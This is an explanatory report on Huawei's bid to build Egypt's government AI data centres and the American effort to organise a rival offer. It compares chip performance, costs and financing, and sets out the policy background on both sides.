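# The US response to Huawei's bid to build Egypt's AI data centres

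## Egypt, Huawei and American AI diplomacy before August 2026

On 26 August 2026 Bloomberg News reported that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment and chip maker, had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government using its own Ascend chips. Bloomberg also reported that the US State Department had contacted the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD, and the software and cloud company Microsoft, about preparing an alternative. Several outlets have relayed that account, including Alhurra, an Arabic-language outlet that the US government founded in 2004, in *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest*. By then Huawei had been selling to Egypt for more than 25 years, while American officials and companies had put most of their effort in the region into the Gulf.

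### What an AI data centre does

A data centre is a building that houses servers and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. An ordinary one mainly stores information and runs routine programs such as databases and accounting, the technology specialist Mohamed Azzam told Alhurra. An AI data centre relies on AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the best known, and Huawei's line is called Ascend. Engineers connect accelerators into a cluster so that one job can run on hundreds or thousands of them. The industry usually measures a site's size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts. A modern accelerator, with its share of networking and cooling, uses somewhat over a kilowatt, so one megawatt supplies several hundred.

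An AI model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training sets their values. A program feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the right one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. Each round depends on results from all the AI chips in the cluster, so they need very fast links between them; a slow link leaves expensive chips idle. Building a leading model from scratch takes tens of thousands of these chips. A government with far fewer can still take an existing open model and train it further on its own records or dialect, which is a much smaller job.

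Inference means using a trained model, for example to answer a user's question or analyse a picture from a camera. The numbers the model learned in training stay fixed. One request may need only one chip or a few, so older accelerators are often adequate, and Huawei's bid allowed for an older Ascend chip in this role. But the total load grows with every user and camera, and unlike a training run, it has no end point.

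Most organisations rent such capacity from a cloud company. The Egyptian government's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which covers 2025 to 2030, gives reasons why a state might prefer its own. A data centre on Egyptian soil would protect national data and reduce its flow across borders. It would also give Egyptian companies and researchers quicker access to computing for jobs that need many GPUs, and provide a place to train young engineers. The government named traffic control, urban planning, agriculture and medical diagnosis as uses, which are more civilian than those Bloomberg would report in August.

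The cybersecurity consultant Mohamed Magdy told Alhurra that keeping servers in the country does not guarantee local control of the software, encryption keys or system updates. Azzam added that a country that buys processors, software and cloud services from one company may later have to rebuild some of its systems to switch suppliers, and that this risk could arise with Western suppliers too. On this view, the most important contract terms are those that determine who holds the keys and who can run the system after the supplier's engineers leave.

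### Egypt's plans

Egypt has more than 100 million people, one of Africa's largest markets and a large supply of engineering graduates. It also lies on the cable route between Europe and Asia. Mahmoud Badawy, an assistant communications minister, counted 15 working submarine cables and three under construction, as Mohamed (2026) reported in *Egypt's ICT sector grows 20.3% as government eyes AI hub status*. *U.S. promotes AI cooperation with Egypt* by Mohamed (2026) covers a speech praising Egypt in which Robert Silverman, the US chargé d'affaires in Cairo, said that cables through the Suez Canal zone carry about 80% of internet traffic between Europe and Asia. Good cables help a data centre answer customers abroad quickly. They matter much less to a cluster that serves Egyptian ministries, so geography explains Egypt's ambition to be a regional hub better than it explains the government's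 own purchase.

Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence published the second edition of the country's AI strategy on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Council for Artificial Intelligence unveiled second edition of National AI Strategy*. The strategy has six parts, on governance, technology, data, infrastructure, talent and the business environment, and centres on a national language model for Arabic. The government wants Egypt to have 30,000 AI professionals and more than 250 successful AI companies by 2030.

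Egypt started with little AI capacity. The computing resource the government listed among its achievements was a machine with 68 GPUs, while Huawei's later bid included about 2,000 accelerators. The strategy reproduces a ranking of national AI capacity that placed Saudi Arabia 14th, the UAE 20th and Egypt 52nd. Egyptian planners said they had studied the experience of other countries, which included both Gulf states, China, Korea, Brazil and Turkey.

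The plan sets out four steps for the data centre itself: survey the need for computing power, design the site, negotiate partnerships with hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), and buy hardware. For the hardware, officials were to negotiate with at least two manufacturers and then sign long-term contracts. Thus, about nineteen months before Huawei's bid became public, Cairo already planned to make suppliers compete. An American counteroffer, even one motivated by alarm, would fit that plan well.

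Egypt was also planning other data centres. While Amr Talaat was still communications minister, the government announced three state-owned data centres to host the applications of ministries and agencies, according to Ahram Online's *Egypt to establish three state-owned data centres to advance digital transformation*. In June 2026 the ministers of electricity, communications and investment met to work on a draft national strategy for data centres and cloud computing. Arab Finance's *Egypt moves ahead with national strategy for data centers and cloud computing* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a joint working group and to map possible sites for investors, with the power supply, network links, incentives and estimated costs at each. The electricity minister, Mahmoud Esmat, offered investors long-term supply arrangements and cited a target of 45% renewable electricity within two years.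 The communications minister, Raafat Hindy, described data centres as part of Egypt's digital sovereignty.

Private investment had begun by then. On 15 June 2026 the telecoms regulator licensed a new arm of Hassan Allam Holding, an Egyptian construction group, to build and run data centres and sell cloud services. Hassan Allam Holding's *Hassan Allam Digital Infrastructure Launch* (2026) puts the initial investment at $400 million and names the investment firm A15 as the group's partner, but gives no capacity in megawatts and no chip supplier. The new arm's intended customers include government institutions and the financial sector, according to Arab Finance's *Hassan Allam Digital obtains NTRA's nod for $400M data centers* (2026). Badawy counted ten data-centre licences in two years.

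Under the licences and the June strategy, investors are expected to put up the money and find customers. Huawei, by contrast, was responding to a tender, a government's request for bids, in which the state is the customer and can weigh price, speed and political risk as it likes. A supplier that already has people and equipment in the country starts with an advantage in a tender.

### Huawei in Egypt since 1999

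Huawei made Cairo its North African headquarters in 1999. *How Huawei's Localization in North Africa Delivered Mixed Returns* (El Kadi, 2022) traces the company's later activity in Egypt through interviews with its staff, customers and students and with government officials, since many of the contracts are not public. In 2005 Huawei opened a training centre in Cairo, its second in Africa, with an initial $20 million. In 2018 the state-owned operator Telecom Egypt signed a $200 million deal with Huawei to develop its 4G mobile network, with backing from Chinese financiers. By 2022 Huawei was arguably Egypt's largest supplier of network equipment and employed about 1,000 people there.

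Much of Huawei's success in winning customers came from low prices and credit. Some analysts put its equipment at about 30% below competitors' prices, although estimates vary widely by product. The China Development Bank, a state lender, lent Huawei $10 billion in 2004 and $20 billion in 2009, which allowed the company to finance its customers' purchases. Western rivals struggled to match these terms.

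Huawei also offered training in Egypt, setting up academies in universities from 2013. In 2019 it began a programme with three ministries to create 100 academies and certify 4,000 people in its technology. It charged less for its certificates than the American network company Cisco did, and waived the fees during the pandemic. In El Kadi's view, the training helps sales because operators and ministries have more reason to buy Huawei equipment when more local engineers can install and repair it. El Kadi also concluded that Huawei improved its image and kept its technological edge while passing on little that would help Egyptians build such equipment themselves. Azzam saw a similar risk in an AI data centre, which could deepen Egypt's dependence unless the supplier transfers real knowledge.

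Huawei expanded from networks into computing in Egypt on 21 May 2024, when it opened a cloud region in Cairo, a group of data centres from which it rents out storage and processing. Al-Monitor's *Huawei launches Egypt public cloud service as China ties grow* (2024) described it as Egypt's first public cloud service. Huawei Cloud (2024) promised to invest $300 million over five years, train 10,000 developers and support 200 local software partners, and it launched an Arabic language model on the same day. Jacqueline Shi, a Huawei Cloud executive, told the audience that the company's chips and training software could help the country build "its data sovereignty". The government adopted similar reasoning in its own strategy eight months later.

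Huawei's $300 million pledge probably restates a good part of the $430 million it had pledged for North Africa in September 2023, since both give the same numbers of partners, developers and trainees. Adding the two together would therefore overstate the commitment. Fierce Network's *Huawei launches Egypt cloud region; releases new Arabic LLM* breaks the earlier pledge into $200 million for the cloud centre, $200 million for software and sales partners and $30 million for training. A year after the launch, Huawei reported 140% growth and over 300 customers across Northern Africa, in a statement that Zawya carried. Fast growth is easy to achieve from a small base, but 300 customers is a real foothold.

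In September 2024, at a China-Africa summit in Beijing, Egyptian agencies signed five memoranda of understanding with Chinese technology companies. Such memoranda record intentions and do not oblige anyone to spend. Huawei's share was narrower than press accounts suggest, as they often treat the five as one deal. The official list appears in *Egypt and China Sign Five Key Agreements* (2024), published by ITIDA, Egypt's agency for the information technology industry. It shows that Huawei agreed to expand its technical support centre from 800 to 1,400 staff, open a development centre before the end of the year, train 1,500 specialists and help start-ups to use its cloud.

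Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese chip company, made the more ambitious promises, which covered research on chip design, an open-source Arabic language model, a cloud service and a $300 million technology fund, separate from Huawei's cloud pledge of the same size. Tsinghua Unigroup and its affiliates were to supply 60% to 70% of the fund, according to ITIDA's *Egypt, China sign MoUs to establish fiber optic cables factories, communications facilities* (2024). The other three memoranda, with FiberHome, ZTE and Hengtong, dealt mostly with cables and telecoms equipment. Cairo was therefore dealing with several Chinese suppliers, but among them only Huawei had a working cloud in the country.

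By the spring of 2026 Huawei was openly selling AI data centres. Huawei (2026) announced that it had released a reference design for such centres in Northern Africa at a summit in Cairo on 28 April, four months before Bloomberg's report. Its executives also presented the SuperPoD, a system that links many accelerators so tightly that they work almost as one machine, according to Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026). Egyptian officials attended the summit, where Ahmed Fahmy, general manager of the company developing Egypt's New Capital, invited technology partners to use the city as a testing ground.

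### American attention turns from the Gulf

Until then, American technology diplomacy and American AI companies had focused more on Saudi Arabia and the UAE, Alhurra reported, citing Bloomberg. Earlier figures support this. The Wilson Center's *Cloud Competition is Heating up in MENA and China Expands its Presence* lists the cloud regions that American companies had in the Middle East and North Africa in 2024: three each for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google, four for Microsoft and five for Oracle. If Huawei's public cloud was the first in Egypt, none of those fifteen regions was there. In March 2024 AWS committed $5.3 billion to Saudi Arabia, nearly eighteen times what Huawei promised Egypt two months later.

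Much of this reflected where the money was. Huawei had also earmarked more for its Saudi cloud, $400 million over five years, than for its Egyptian one. But the Gulf states had also worked for their place. In *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*, Almheiri (2026), the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, wrote that the country was "all in" on the United States in AI after years of building relationships and trust, though an attaché would be expected to say so. Egypt could hardly have made the same claim, given its Huawei networks and Chinese memoranda. In both countries, the sale of advanced American chips also depended on US export rules.

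Washington began courting Cairo in 2026. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau visited in January, and allAfrica carried an official account of talks involving technology companies and Egyptian officials. In May AWS sent a delegation to Hindy. Arab Finance's *AWS eyes broader expansion in Egypt's AI, cloud computing infrastructure* (2026), which relays a statement on the meeting, reports that they discussed larger AWS investments and specialised computing infrastructure for putting AI models to use, but it gives neither a sum nor a construction date. At least one American company was therefore talking to the government about AI computing well before the State Department sought a counteroffer, although AWS was not among the three companies that Bloomberg named.

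The most public effort came on 21 July, when the US embassy held a forum in Cairo called "From Silicon Valley to the Nile Valley". Silverman promoted the US AI Exports Program, a scheme to sell allied countries complete packages of hardware, software, cloud services and security. He told the audience that whoever built Egypt's data centres would become its strategic as well as commercial partner. Mohamed (2026) reported in *Around 2,000 U.S. companies operate in Egypt* that Landau, in a video message, warned against "less capable, less trustworthy alternatives" and promised that American chips would transform Egypt. Badawy listed closer work with American technology companies among Egypt's priorities.

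In Mohamed's accounts of the day, American officials made a sales pitch but no specific offer, and none of them named Huawei, a site, a price or a number of chips. Steven Haines, an assistant secretary of commerce, came closest to a plan. *Egypt is a serious market with tremendous potential* (Mohamed, 2026) gives his agenda, which was to find commercially viable projects in data centres, cloud services and Arabic AI, match Egyptian companies with American suppliers, and remove obstacles in policy and market access. He asked Egyptian companies to propose the projects they most wanted. Five weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had already answered a request from the Egyptian government itself.

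## What Huawei offered

Huawei proposed to supply 2,008 Ascend chips and complete the project within 12 months. Of these chips, 1,408 would come from its newest line, the Ascend 950 series, and form a cloud for training AI models. The other 600 would go into two inference clusters, for which Huawei offered either more 950s or the older 910B. The offer also covered the data-centre environment needed to run the chips, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei bids to supply Egypt with 2,008 AI chips*.

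These details all come from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to people familiar with the bid and reviewed documents, including a 102-page presentation. The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* gives the fullest account of their findings. Huawei declined to comment. Its partner in the bid, the Chinese speech and surveillance company iFlytek, did not respond, nor did Egypt's foreign ministry.

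### Surveillance, the military and iFlytek's part

The data centres would serve Egypt's military, surveillance and other public services, according to Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. The military use is the least clear, since the outlets that relay Bloomberg don't say which branch of the armed forces would use the data centres or for what. They give much more detail on surveillance.

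Huawei and iFlytek offered software to recognise individuals and vehicles and check them against a national population database. Software of this kind typically finds a person or vehicle in a camera image, converts that part of the image to a string of numbers and searches stored records for the closest match. Using only its own footage, a system can show that the same man passed two cameras, but if it can also search a population database that includes photographs, it can find his name and any other information the state holds under it.

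The second product was "situation awareness", which the documents describe as a "one screen panoramic view of the city". theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*, an analyst's commentary on the bid, also describes a link to the civil registry, where a state records events such as births and marriages. Other accounts mention only the population database. A registry link would tie the system more closely to everyday administration and make it harder to replace.

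One slide gave examples of "basic video applications" that carried the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the country's police. The bidders most likely reused material from work for Chinese police, and the slide does not show that the ministry had any role in the Egyptian project. However, theCUBE Research cites Human Rights Watch's finding that iFlytek supplied the ministry with technology for identifying people by voice. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and iFlytek on its Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. Alhurra noted that the department gave different reasons for each.

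The documents are a sales proposal, and the Egyptian request that prompted them is not public, so it is unclear how much of the surveillance system Cairo asked for and how much Huawei and iFlytek added to make the offer more attractive. The same hardware could also be used for quite different purposes. Azzam, the specialist who spoke to Alhurra, listed healthcare, education, agriculture and energy among them.

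### The missing price

Egypt has not disclosed the value of Huawei's offer or said when it expects to decide. The published accounts also give no location, capacity in megawatts or financing terms. If each chip needs a little over a kilowatt, 2,008 chips would need between two and three megawatts, which is small for a data centre.

theCUBE Research regards finance as the decisive part of the bid and writes that Huawei priced it in a currency Egypt can readily obtain. That would be a real advantage for a country short of dollars. But the accounts that keep closest to Bloomberg mention neither a price nor a currency, so this is better read as the analyst's inference.

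Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the more expensive version of the 950, but notes that no authoritative figure exists. At that price, 2,008 chips would cost about $40 million. Buildings, power, cooling, networking, software and iFlytek's applications would cost extra. But Huawei might discount heavily to win a first foreign customer, as it often did with telecoms equipment.

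### The chips' published speeds

Chip makers state speed in petaflops, or quadrillions of calculations per second. The figure depends on how many bits the chip uses to represent each number. Calculations with 4-bit numbers (FP4) run faster than those with 8-bit (FP8) or 16-bit (FP16) numbers, but they are less precise. A fair comparison of two chips uses the same number of bits for both.

Huawei makes two versions of the 950 from the same processor die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. The 950PR has slower, cheaper memory and suits the first stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's request. The 950DT has faster memory and suits training and the second stage of inference, in which the model generates its answer. The Next Web says the chip in the bid is the 950DT, while other accounts mention only the 950 series.

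Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced the 950DT's planned specifications about a year before the bid became public. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) said the chip would deliver 1 petaflop in FP8 and 2 petaflops in FP4. It would have 144 GB of memory, readable at 4 terabytes per second, and links to other chips with a total capacity of 2 terabytes per second. Xu promised the chip for the last quarter of 2026. In June, WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) gave an earlier date, in the same month that Bloomberg reported the bid, so Huawei was offering Egypt a chip that had barely reached the market.

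Epoch AI lists the 910B with 64 GB of memory, less than half as much as the 950DT. Xu did not give the 910B's speed, but said that a system of 384 chips of the next model, the 910C, reaches 300 petaflops, or about 0.78 petaflops per chip. That must be a 16-bit figure or close to it, because Tom's Hardware lists no FP8 or FP4 support for the 910C. The 910C combines two dies and has twice the memory of a 910B. If the 910B also has half the 910C's speed, it reaches about 0.39 petaflops in FP16.

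### Is the order worth "a few hundred" Nvidia chips?

The Next Web reports that, under typical training conditions, the full order has roughly the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. Published chip speeds support that estimate. If all 2,008 of Huawei's chips are 950s, which each reach 2 petaflops in FP4, their combined speed is 4,016 petaflops. Nvidia's B300, from its Blackwell generation, reaches 13.5 petaflops in FP4, according to Epoch AI, so the order is equal to about 300 B300s.

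However, FP4 is more common in inference than in training. In FP8 the B300's lead over the 950DT is smaller, so matching Huawei's offer would take more B300s, though still hundreds. The choice of Nvidia chip matters more, because "a few hundred" is right only for a current chip. The H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, reaches 1.979 petaflops in FP8, so Huawei's 2,008 petaflops would equal 1,015 H100s.

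If Huawei put 910Bs in the inference clusters, Egypt would get about a quarter less computing power from the same number of chips. The 1,408 chips in the training cloud would provide 2,816 petaflops in FP4, equal to 209 B300s. The 910Bs would add nothing to a strict FP4 count, since they appear to lack that format. Even if their estimated 16-bit speed is compared with the B300's 4-bit speed, which favours Nvidia, all 600 would add the equivalent of only 17 B300s. The whole order would then equal between 209 and 226 B300s, which is still a few hundred.

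The comparison will also soon be out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's performance lead per chip over Huawei to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, when a 12-month build would be finishing. At that ratio, the whole order would equal about 115 Nvidia chips.

### Memory, links and software

The 950DT compares better with the B300 on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. When a language model writes an answer, the processor has to read the model's numbers from memory repeatedly, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. The B300 reads its memory at 8 terabytes per second, twice as fast as the 950DT. By this measure, 2,008 of the 950DTs equal about 1,000 B300s, more than three times as many as by arithmetic speed. The same number of 950PRs, which read at 1.6 terabytes per second, would equal about 400.

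Memory also changes the cost comparison. Azzam called Huawei's processors a less expensive alternative to Nvidia's, which is true per chip. Epoch AI puts the B300 at roughly $40,000, against an assumed price of about $20,000 for an Ascend. But 297 B300s would cost about $12 million, while the 2,008 Ascend chips needed to match their arithmetic speed would cost $40 million. For work limited by memory speed, the costs are about equal. Unless Huawei sold well below the assumed price, Egypt would not save money on chips, and its reasons for choosing Huawei would have to be credit, speed of delivery, or freedom from American conditions.

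The links between chips are harder to judge. Nvidia connects 72 Blackwell chips so that all of them can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei connects up to 8,192 chips, but in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and up to eight groups. Chips in the same rack have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip crosses shared links that may be congested. The 1,408 training chips would exactly fill 22 racks, although the published accounts do not describe the layout. Because 22 racks are more than one group, a training job that used every chip would send some of its data over the slower links. Engineers can reduce the slowdown by keeping the heaviest traffic within a rack, but this takes good software.

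Software is probably Huawei's greatest weakness. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature, so programs tend to use less of the chip's stated speed. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. The 910C's stated 16-bit speed is 79% of the H100's. Training has caused more trouble than inference. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia.

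The gap may be narrowing. DIGITIMES reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors he aimed to rely on Huawei chips for training. DeepSeek has also released tools that let developers use the same programming interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. But the pool of developers remains small. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei counted 5,270 active in a month. An Egyptian ministry could not easily hire people with this experience at home and would probably depend on Huawei's engineers for some time.

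The system is still powerful enough for the work described in the bid. Its 2,008 chips could easily handle adapting an existing Arabic model and analysing camera footage. Azzam saw the project as a first step that could support medium-sized government and business applications.

### Why so small an order mattered

If completed, the sale would be the first publicly confirmed export of Ascend chips, according to Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. It would show that a foreign government was willing to build on Huawei's hardware and that Huawei could deliver it, both of which Huawei had been trying to prove for more than a year.

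In the summer of 2025, Huawei approached possible buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, offering 910B chips, reportedly in the low thousands. No deals had followed when Digital Watch published *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*. The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia* reports that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the UAE had shown no interest, the state of the talks in Thailand was uncertain, and discussions in Malaysia over about 3,000 chips were unresolved. It also reports that talks in Saudi Arabia, which involved the Saudi Data & AI Authority, had gone further but had produced no confirmed sale.

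Huawei had little to offer these buyers. The Next Web reports that it offered its second-best chip because it could not make enough of the better 910C. The Gulf states were also negotiating for far larger numbers of American chips, and US guidance had warned that using some Ascend chips could breach American export rules. In Egypt, by contrast, Huawei was offering its newest chip to a government that had few American offers. Only the 910B option for the inference clusters resembled its earlier offer.

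A first sale may be worth more to Huawei than its revenue because it could lead to larger ones. The company became the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment partly by making small first deliveries to markets that its rivals neglected. In July 2025 Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that some American officials feared a repeat, in which Huawei would lock in customers with small shipments and send larger ones later. The fear is plausible, given the cost of changing suppliers that Azzam described. It is less certain that Huawei could make enough chips for the larger shipments.

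The claim to be first depends on the word "confirmed". In May 2025 TrendForce (2025) relayed reports that a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, was using servers with eight Ascend chips each, but Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold none in Malaysia. Some Ascend chips may therefore already be running abroad without Huawei having acknowledged a sale.

Nobody appears to have confirmed another export since the Egyptian bid became public. The nearest candidate is again Malaysia, which was considering 910Cs for a national AI project worth about $494 million. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that the government had not announced a choice of supplier. In Latin America, Huawei was only considering whether to deploy Ascend chips, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*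 (Patrick, 2026).

By the autumn, demand in China was as much of an obstacle as reluctance abroad. 虎嗅网 reported in October that Xu had said Ascend production fell far short of what Chinese customers wanted and that Huawei had no plans for a full overseas expansion. Quoted prices for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, mainly because its memory had become more expensive. If Huawei had offered Egypt a fixed price in August, the deal would have looked less profitable by October.

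Huawei could still spare the chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, and Egypt's order would take at most 0.6% of them. Epoch AI assumes these will be a version with 96 GB of memory, because memory is scarce. It is unclear from accounts of the bid which version Egypt would get. Each 96 GB chip would hold a third less of a model than the larger version.

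## How Washington tried to assemble a rival offer

When the Trump administration learned of Huawei's pitch, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a consortium to make a rival bid. Microsoft declined to comment on Bloomberg's report, and Nvidia and AMD did not respond, according to The Next Web. By the end of August, none of the three had confirmed it would take part.

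These contacts fall well short of a bid, which would need a lead company, a number of chips, a price and a delivery date. Nobody has reported any of these for the American side. As of 27 August, Channel Insider had found no confirmation of a competing bid, and Alhurra wrote just before Xi Jinping's visit that it was unclear whether anyone had submitted one. Two weeks later, Lee (2026) wrote in Alhurra's *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* that Washington had "responded with a rival offer", but gave no terms or date. The phrase probably refers to the approach to the companies.

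Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, an analyst's newsletter, wrote that Washington reacted immediately, but the published accounts also don't specify when officials learned of the bid or first called the companies. At the Cairo forum on 21 July, American officials were still asking Egyptian companies to suggest projects, and if they already knew about Huawei's bid, they didn't disclose it.

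Nvidia and AMD normally compete for the same chip orders, while Microsoft runs data centres and rents out computing power. The department may have wanted a consortium that could offer chips from either designer, with Microsoft running the site or supplying the cloud software. This is a guess, since Bloomberg reported that it was unclear what the American proposal would contain. The accounts mention no construction company, lender or American counterpart to iFlytek.

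Officials said little on the record. A State Department spokesperson described Egypt as one of "dozens of countries" with which the department was discussing American leadership in AI, and said Washington was willing to help other governments develop and use AI while respecting their sovereignty. The department also pointed to the American AI Exports Program, which the US embassy had promoted in Cairo in July, but would not say whether federal money was available for Egypt.

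Channel Insider noted that a rival proposal would give Egypt competing offers from two technology ecosystems, and so more bargaining power. That depends on the Americans submitting one. Egyptian officials could use a written American price to get better terms from Huawei, but they could do much less with news that the State Department had contacted Nvidia.

### The case for American chips

In public, the officials emphasised trust, capability and sovereignty. Landau had warned Egyptians in July against less capable and less trustworthy alternatives, but the August statement was milder. Analysts have made more specific arguments. Azzam told Alhurra that Nvidia's processors currently offer more computing power and better-established software tools.

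Software is a stronger argument for the US offer than speed. Huawei made up for its slower chips by offering more of them, but a ministry could more easily find engineers who know Nvidia's tools. theCUBE Research adds that Nvidia and AMD chips support open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Egypt could host such a model itself instead of renting access to one. Huawei's Ascend chips also run DeepSeek's open models, so this advantage is one of degree.

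American companies could also supply the chips more easily. A few hundred accelerators is a tiny order for Nvidia, while Huawei's main difficulty is making enough chips, and it could not meet demand in China. Azzam warned that tighter American restrictions could affect Huawei's deliveries of chips or software updates even after the centre had opened. That risk would last for years, because a data centre needs replacements for failed chips and usually more capacity as it gains users. But Azzam also said that Huawei's processors might be easier to obtain, since the US limits access to some of its own technology. Nvidia needs Washington's permission to ship its chips to Egypt.

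theCUBE Research thinks the best reason to choose the American side is that Egypt could more easily change its mind later. American restrictions appear in export licences, which a buyer can read, negotiate over and sometimes challenge in court. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese companies to help the state's intelligence services, and no supply contract would spell out what that involves.

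The same analysis rejects the claim that American technology makes a country sovereign. One reason is the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data held by American companies, even if it is stored abroad. The law could cover a data centre that Microsoft operated in Egypt. It would matter much less if Egypt bought the chips and ran the servers itself.

On trust, theCUBE Research cites a 2018 report in the French newspaper Le Monde, which alleged that data from the African Union's Huawei-equipped headquarters in Addis Ababa went to Shanghai every night for five years. All the parties denied it, and nobody has publicly confirmed how the alleged transfer worked. The report is weak evidence about Huawei's conduct, but it may still worry African officials choosing a supplier.

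### Price, dollars and a missing timetable

Adeli thought Huawei would build faster and probably more cheaply than any American alternative, but had no American price to compare because nobody has published one. Enough Nvidia chips to match the speed of Huawei's order are estimated to cost about $12 million, so American chips would not necessarily lose on price alone.

Credit is a more serious problem. theCUBE Research lists the strains on Egypt's finances: external debt of more than $165 billion, an International Monetary Fund programme ending in December 2026, and Suez Canal revenue down to about $4.67 billion. Egypt has also doubled its currency swap with China, a central bank arrangement that makes it easier to pay Chinese suppliers without using dollars. theCUBE Research concludes that an American bid in dollars could not compete without concessional finance (loans on easier terms than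 the market offers).

This argument is good for large projects but poor for this tender, because twelve million dollars is roughly a quarter of one percent of that canal revenue. The buildings, cooling and software would add to the bill, but Egypt could probably find the dollars if it wanted the system. Finance would matter far more for the larger orders that might follow. The author's firm, Agentcy Labs, sells assessments of the contract terms that the article warns governments about.

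Licence conditions would be harder to assess. Egypt would need a US licence to receive advanced American chips, and Washington could withdraw it. Based on the UAE's experience, theCUBE Research expects a licence to include conditions on who may work at a site run by Microsoft. Adeli argues that Washington now negotiates access to advanced chips country by country. Cairo would therefore have to compare Huawei's 102-page proposal with an American one whose conditions were not yet settled.

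The Americans also gave no completion date. Huawei promised to finish in 12 months, and theCUBE Research advises Egypt to consider an American bid unviable if it cannot match this. That seems too strict, since a ministry might reasonably wait a few months longer for better software. But the ministry cannot weigh the delay against the benefit if the bidder gives no timetable.

The American side could have improved its offer by giving Egypt more control. According to theCUBE Research, neither supplier's usual way of working would let Egypt run the system independently. To do that, Cairo would have to insist on its own administrators with full access, encryption keys held by an Egyptian body, and a record of everything the supplier's engineers did. Offering these terms would have cost little compared with supplying chips, and would have made the spokesperson's promise to respect sovereignty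 more concrete.

### How the American AI Exports Program works

President Trump ordered the programme's creation within 90 days in Executive Order 14320, issued on 23 July 2025. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration announced the launch on 21 October, the last day allowed, according to Abrams's article for the law firm Steptoe, *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. Companies could not apply until 1 April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused.

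The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which cover everything a customer needs to use AI. The call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, divides a package into five layers:

- AI hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
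- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, farming, defence or government administration

Companies apply as a consortium. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that offers all five layers, though a customer may buy only some of them. It does not need a buyer when it applies, but it must name at least one target country or region and describe the foreign competition there. One American company, the anchor member, submits the proposal and deals with the government. The largest supplier by value in each layer must also be a member.

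Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of its hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the US. This test is demanding because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. A package that falls short can still qualify if Commerce decides it serves the national interest. Members, subcontractors and local partners cannot come from a "country of concern", a group that includes China.

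According to the call, proposals generally have a stronger case where American engagement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. The Egyptian tender fits this description almost exactly.

Commerce puts the packages it selects on a "menu" that American diplomats and trade officials show to foreign buyers. Selected consortia can get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licences and priority referrals to federal lenders. They may ask for direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance or money for feasibility studies. Each agency still applies its own lending standards, and selection does not guarantee finance or a licence.

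The law firm Pillsbury names ExportAI as one possible source of the money. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, the government's export lender, launched the initiative on 21 May 2026 with the Commerce Department's selected packages in mind. A loan of this kind could have eased Egypt's dollar shortage by spreading the payments over several years.

### Was the programme any use in Egypt?

Consortia had submitted 78 applications to the programme by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), but the programme had still sold nothing by August. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that David Fogel, a Commerce official, said the number of applications was three times what the department had expected and called the contest with China "a race America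 has to win". It also reports officials' concern that Commerce and the State Department had too few staff for the work.

When Bloomberg reported Huawei's bid eight weeks later, the Commerce Department had not yet selected any package. An "on-demand" consortium would have suited a case like Egypt's better, because it forms around a specific foreign deal and needs only the layers that the deal requires. But in late September the department's *AI Consortia* page still marked this route as "coming soon".

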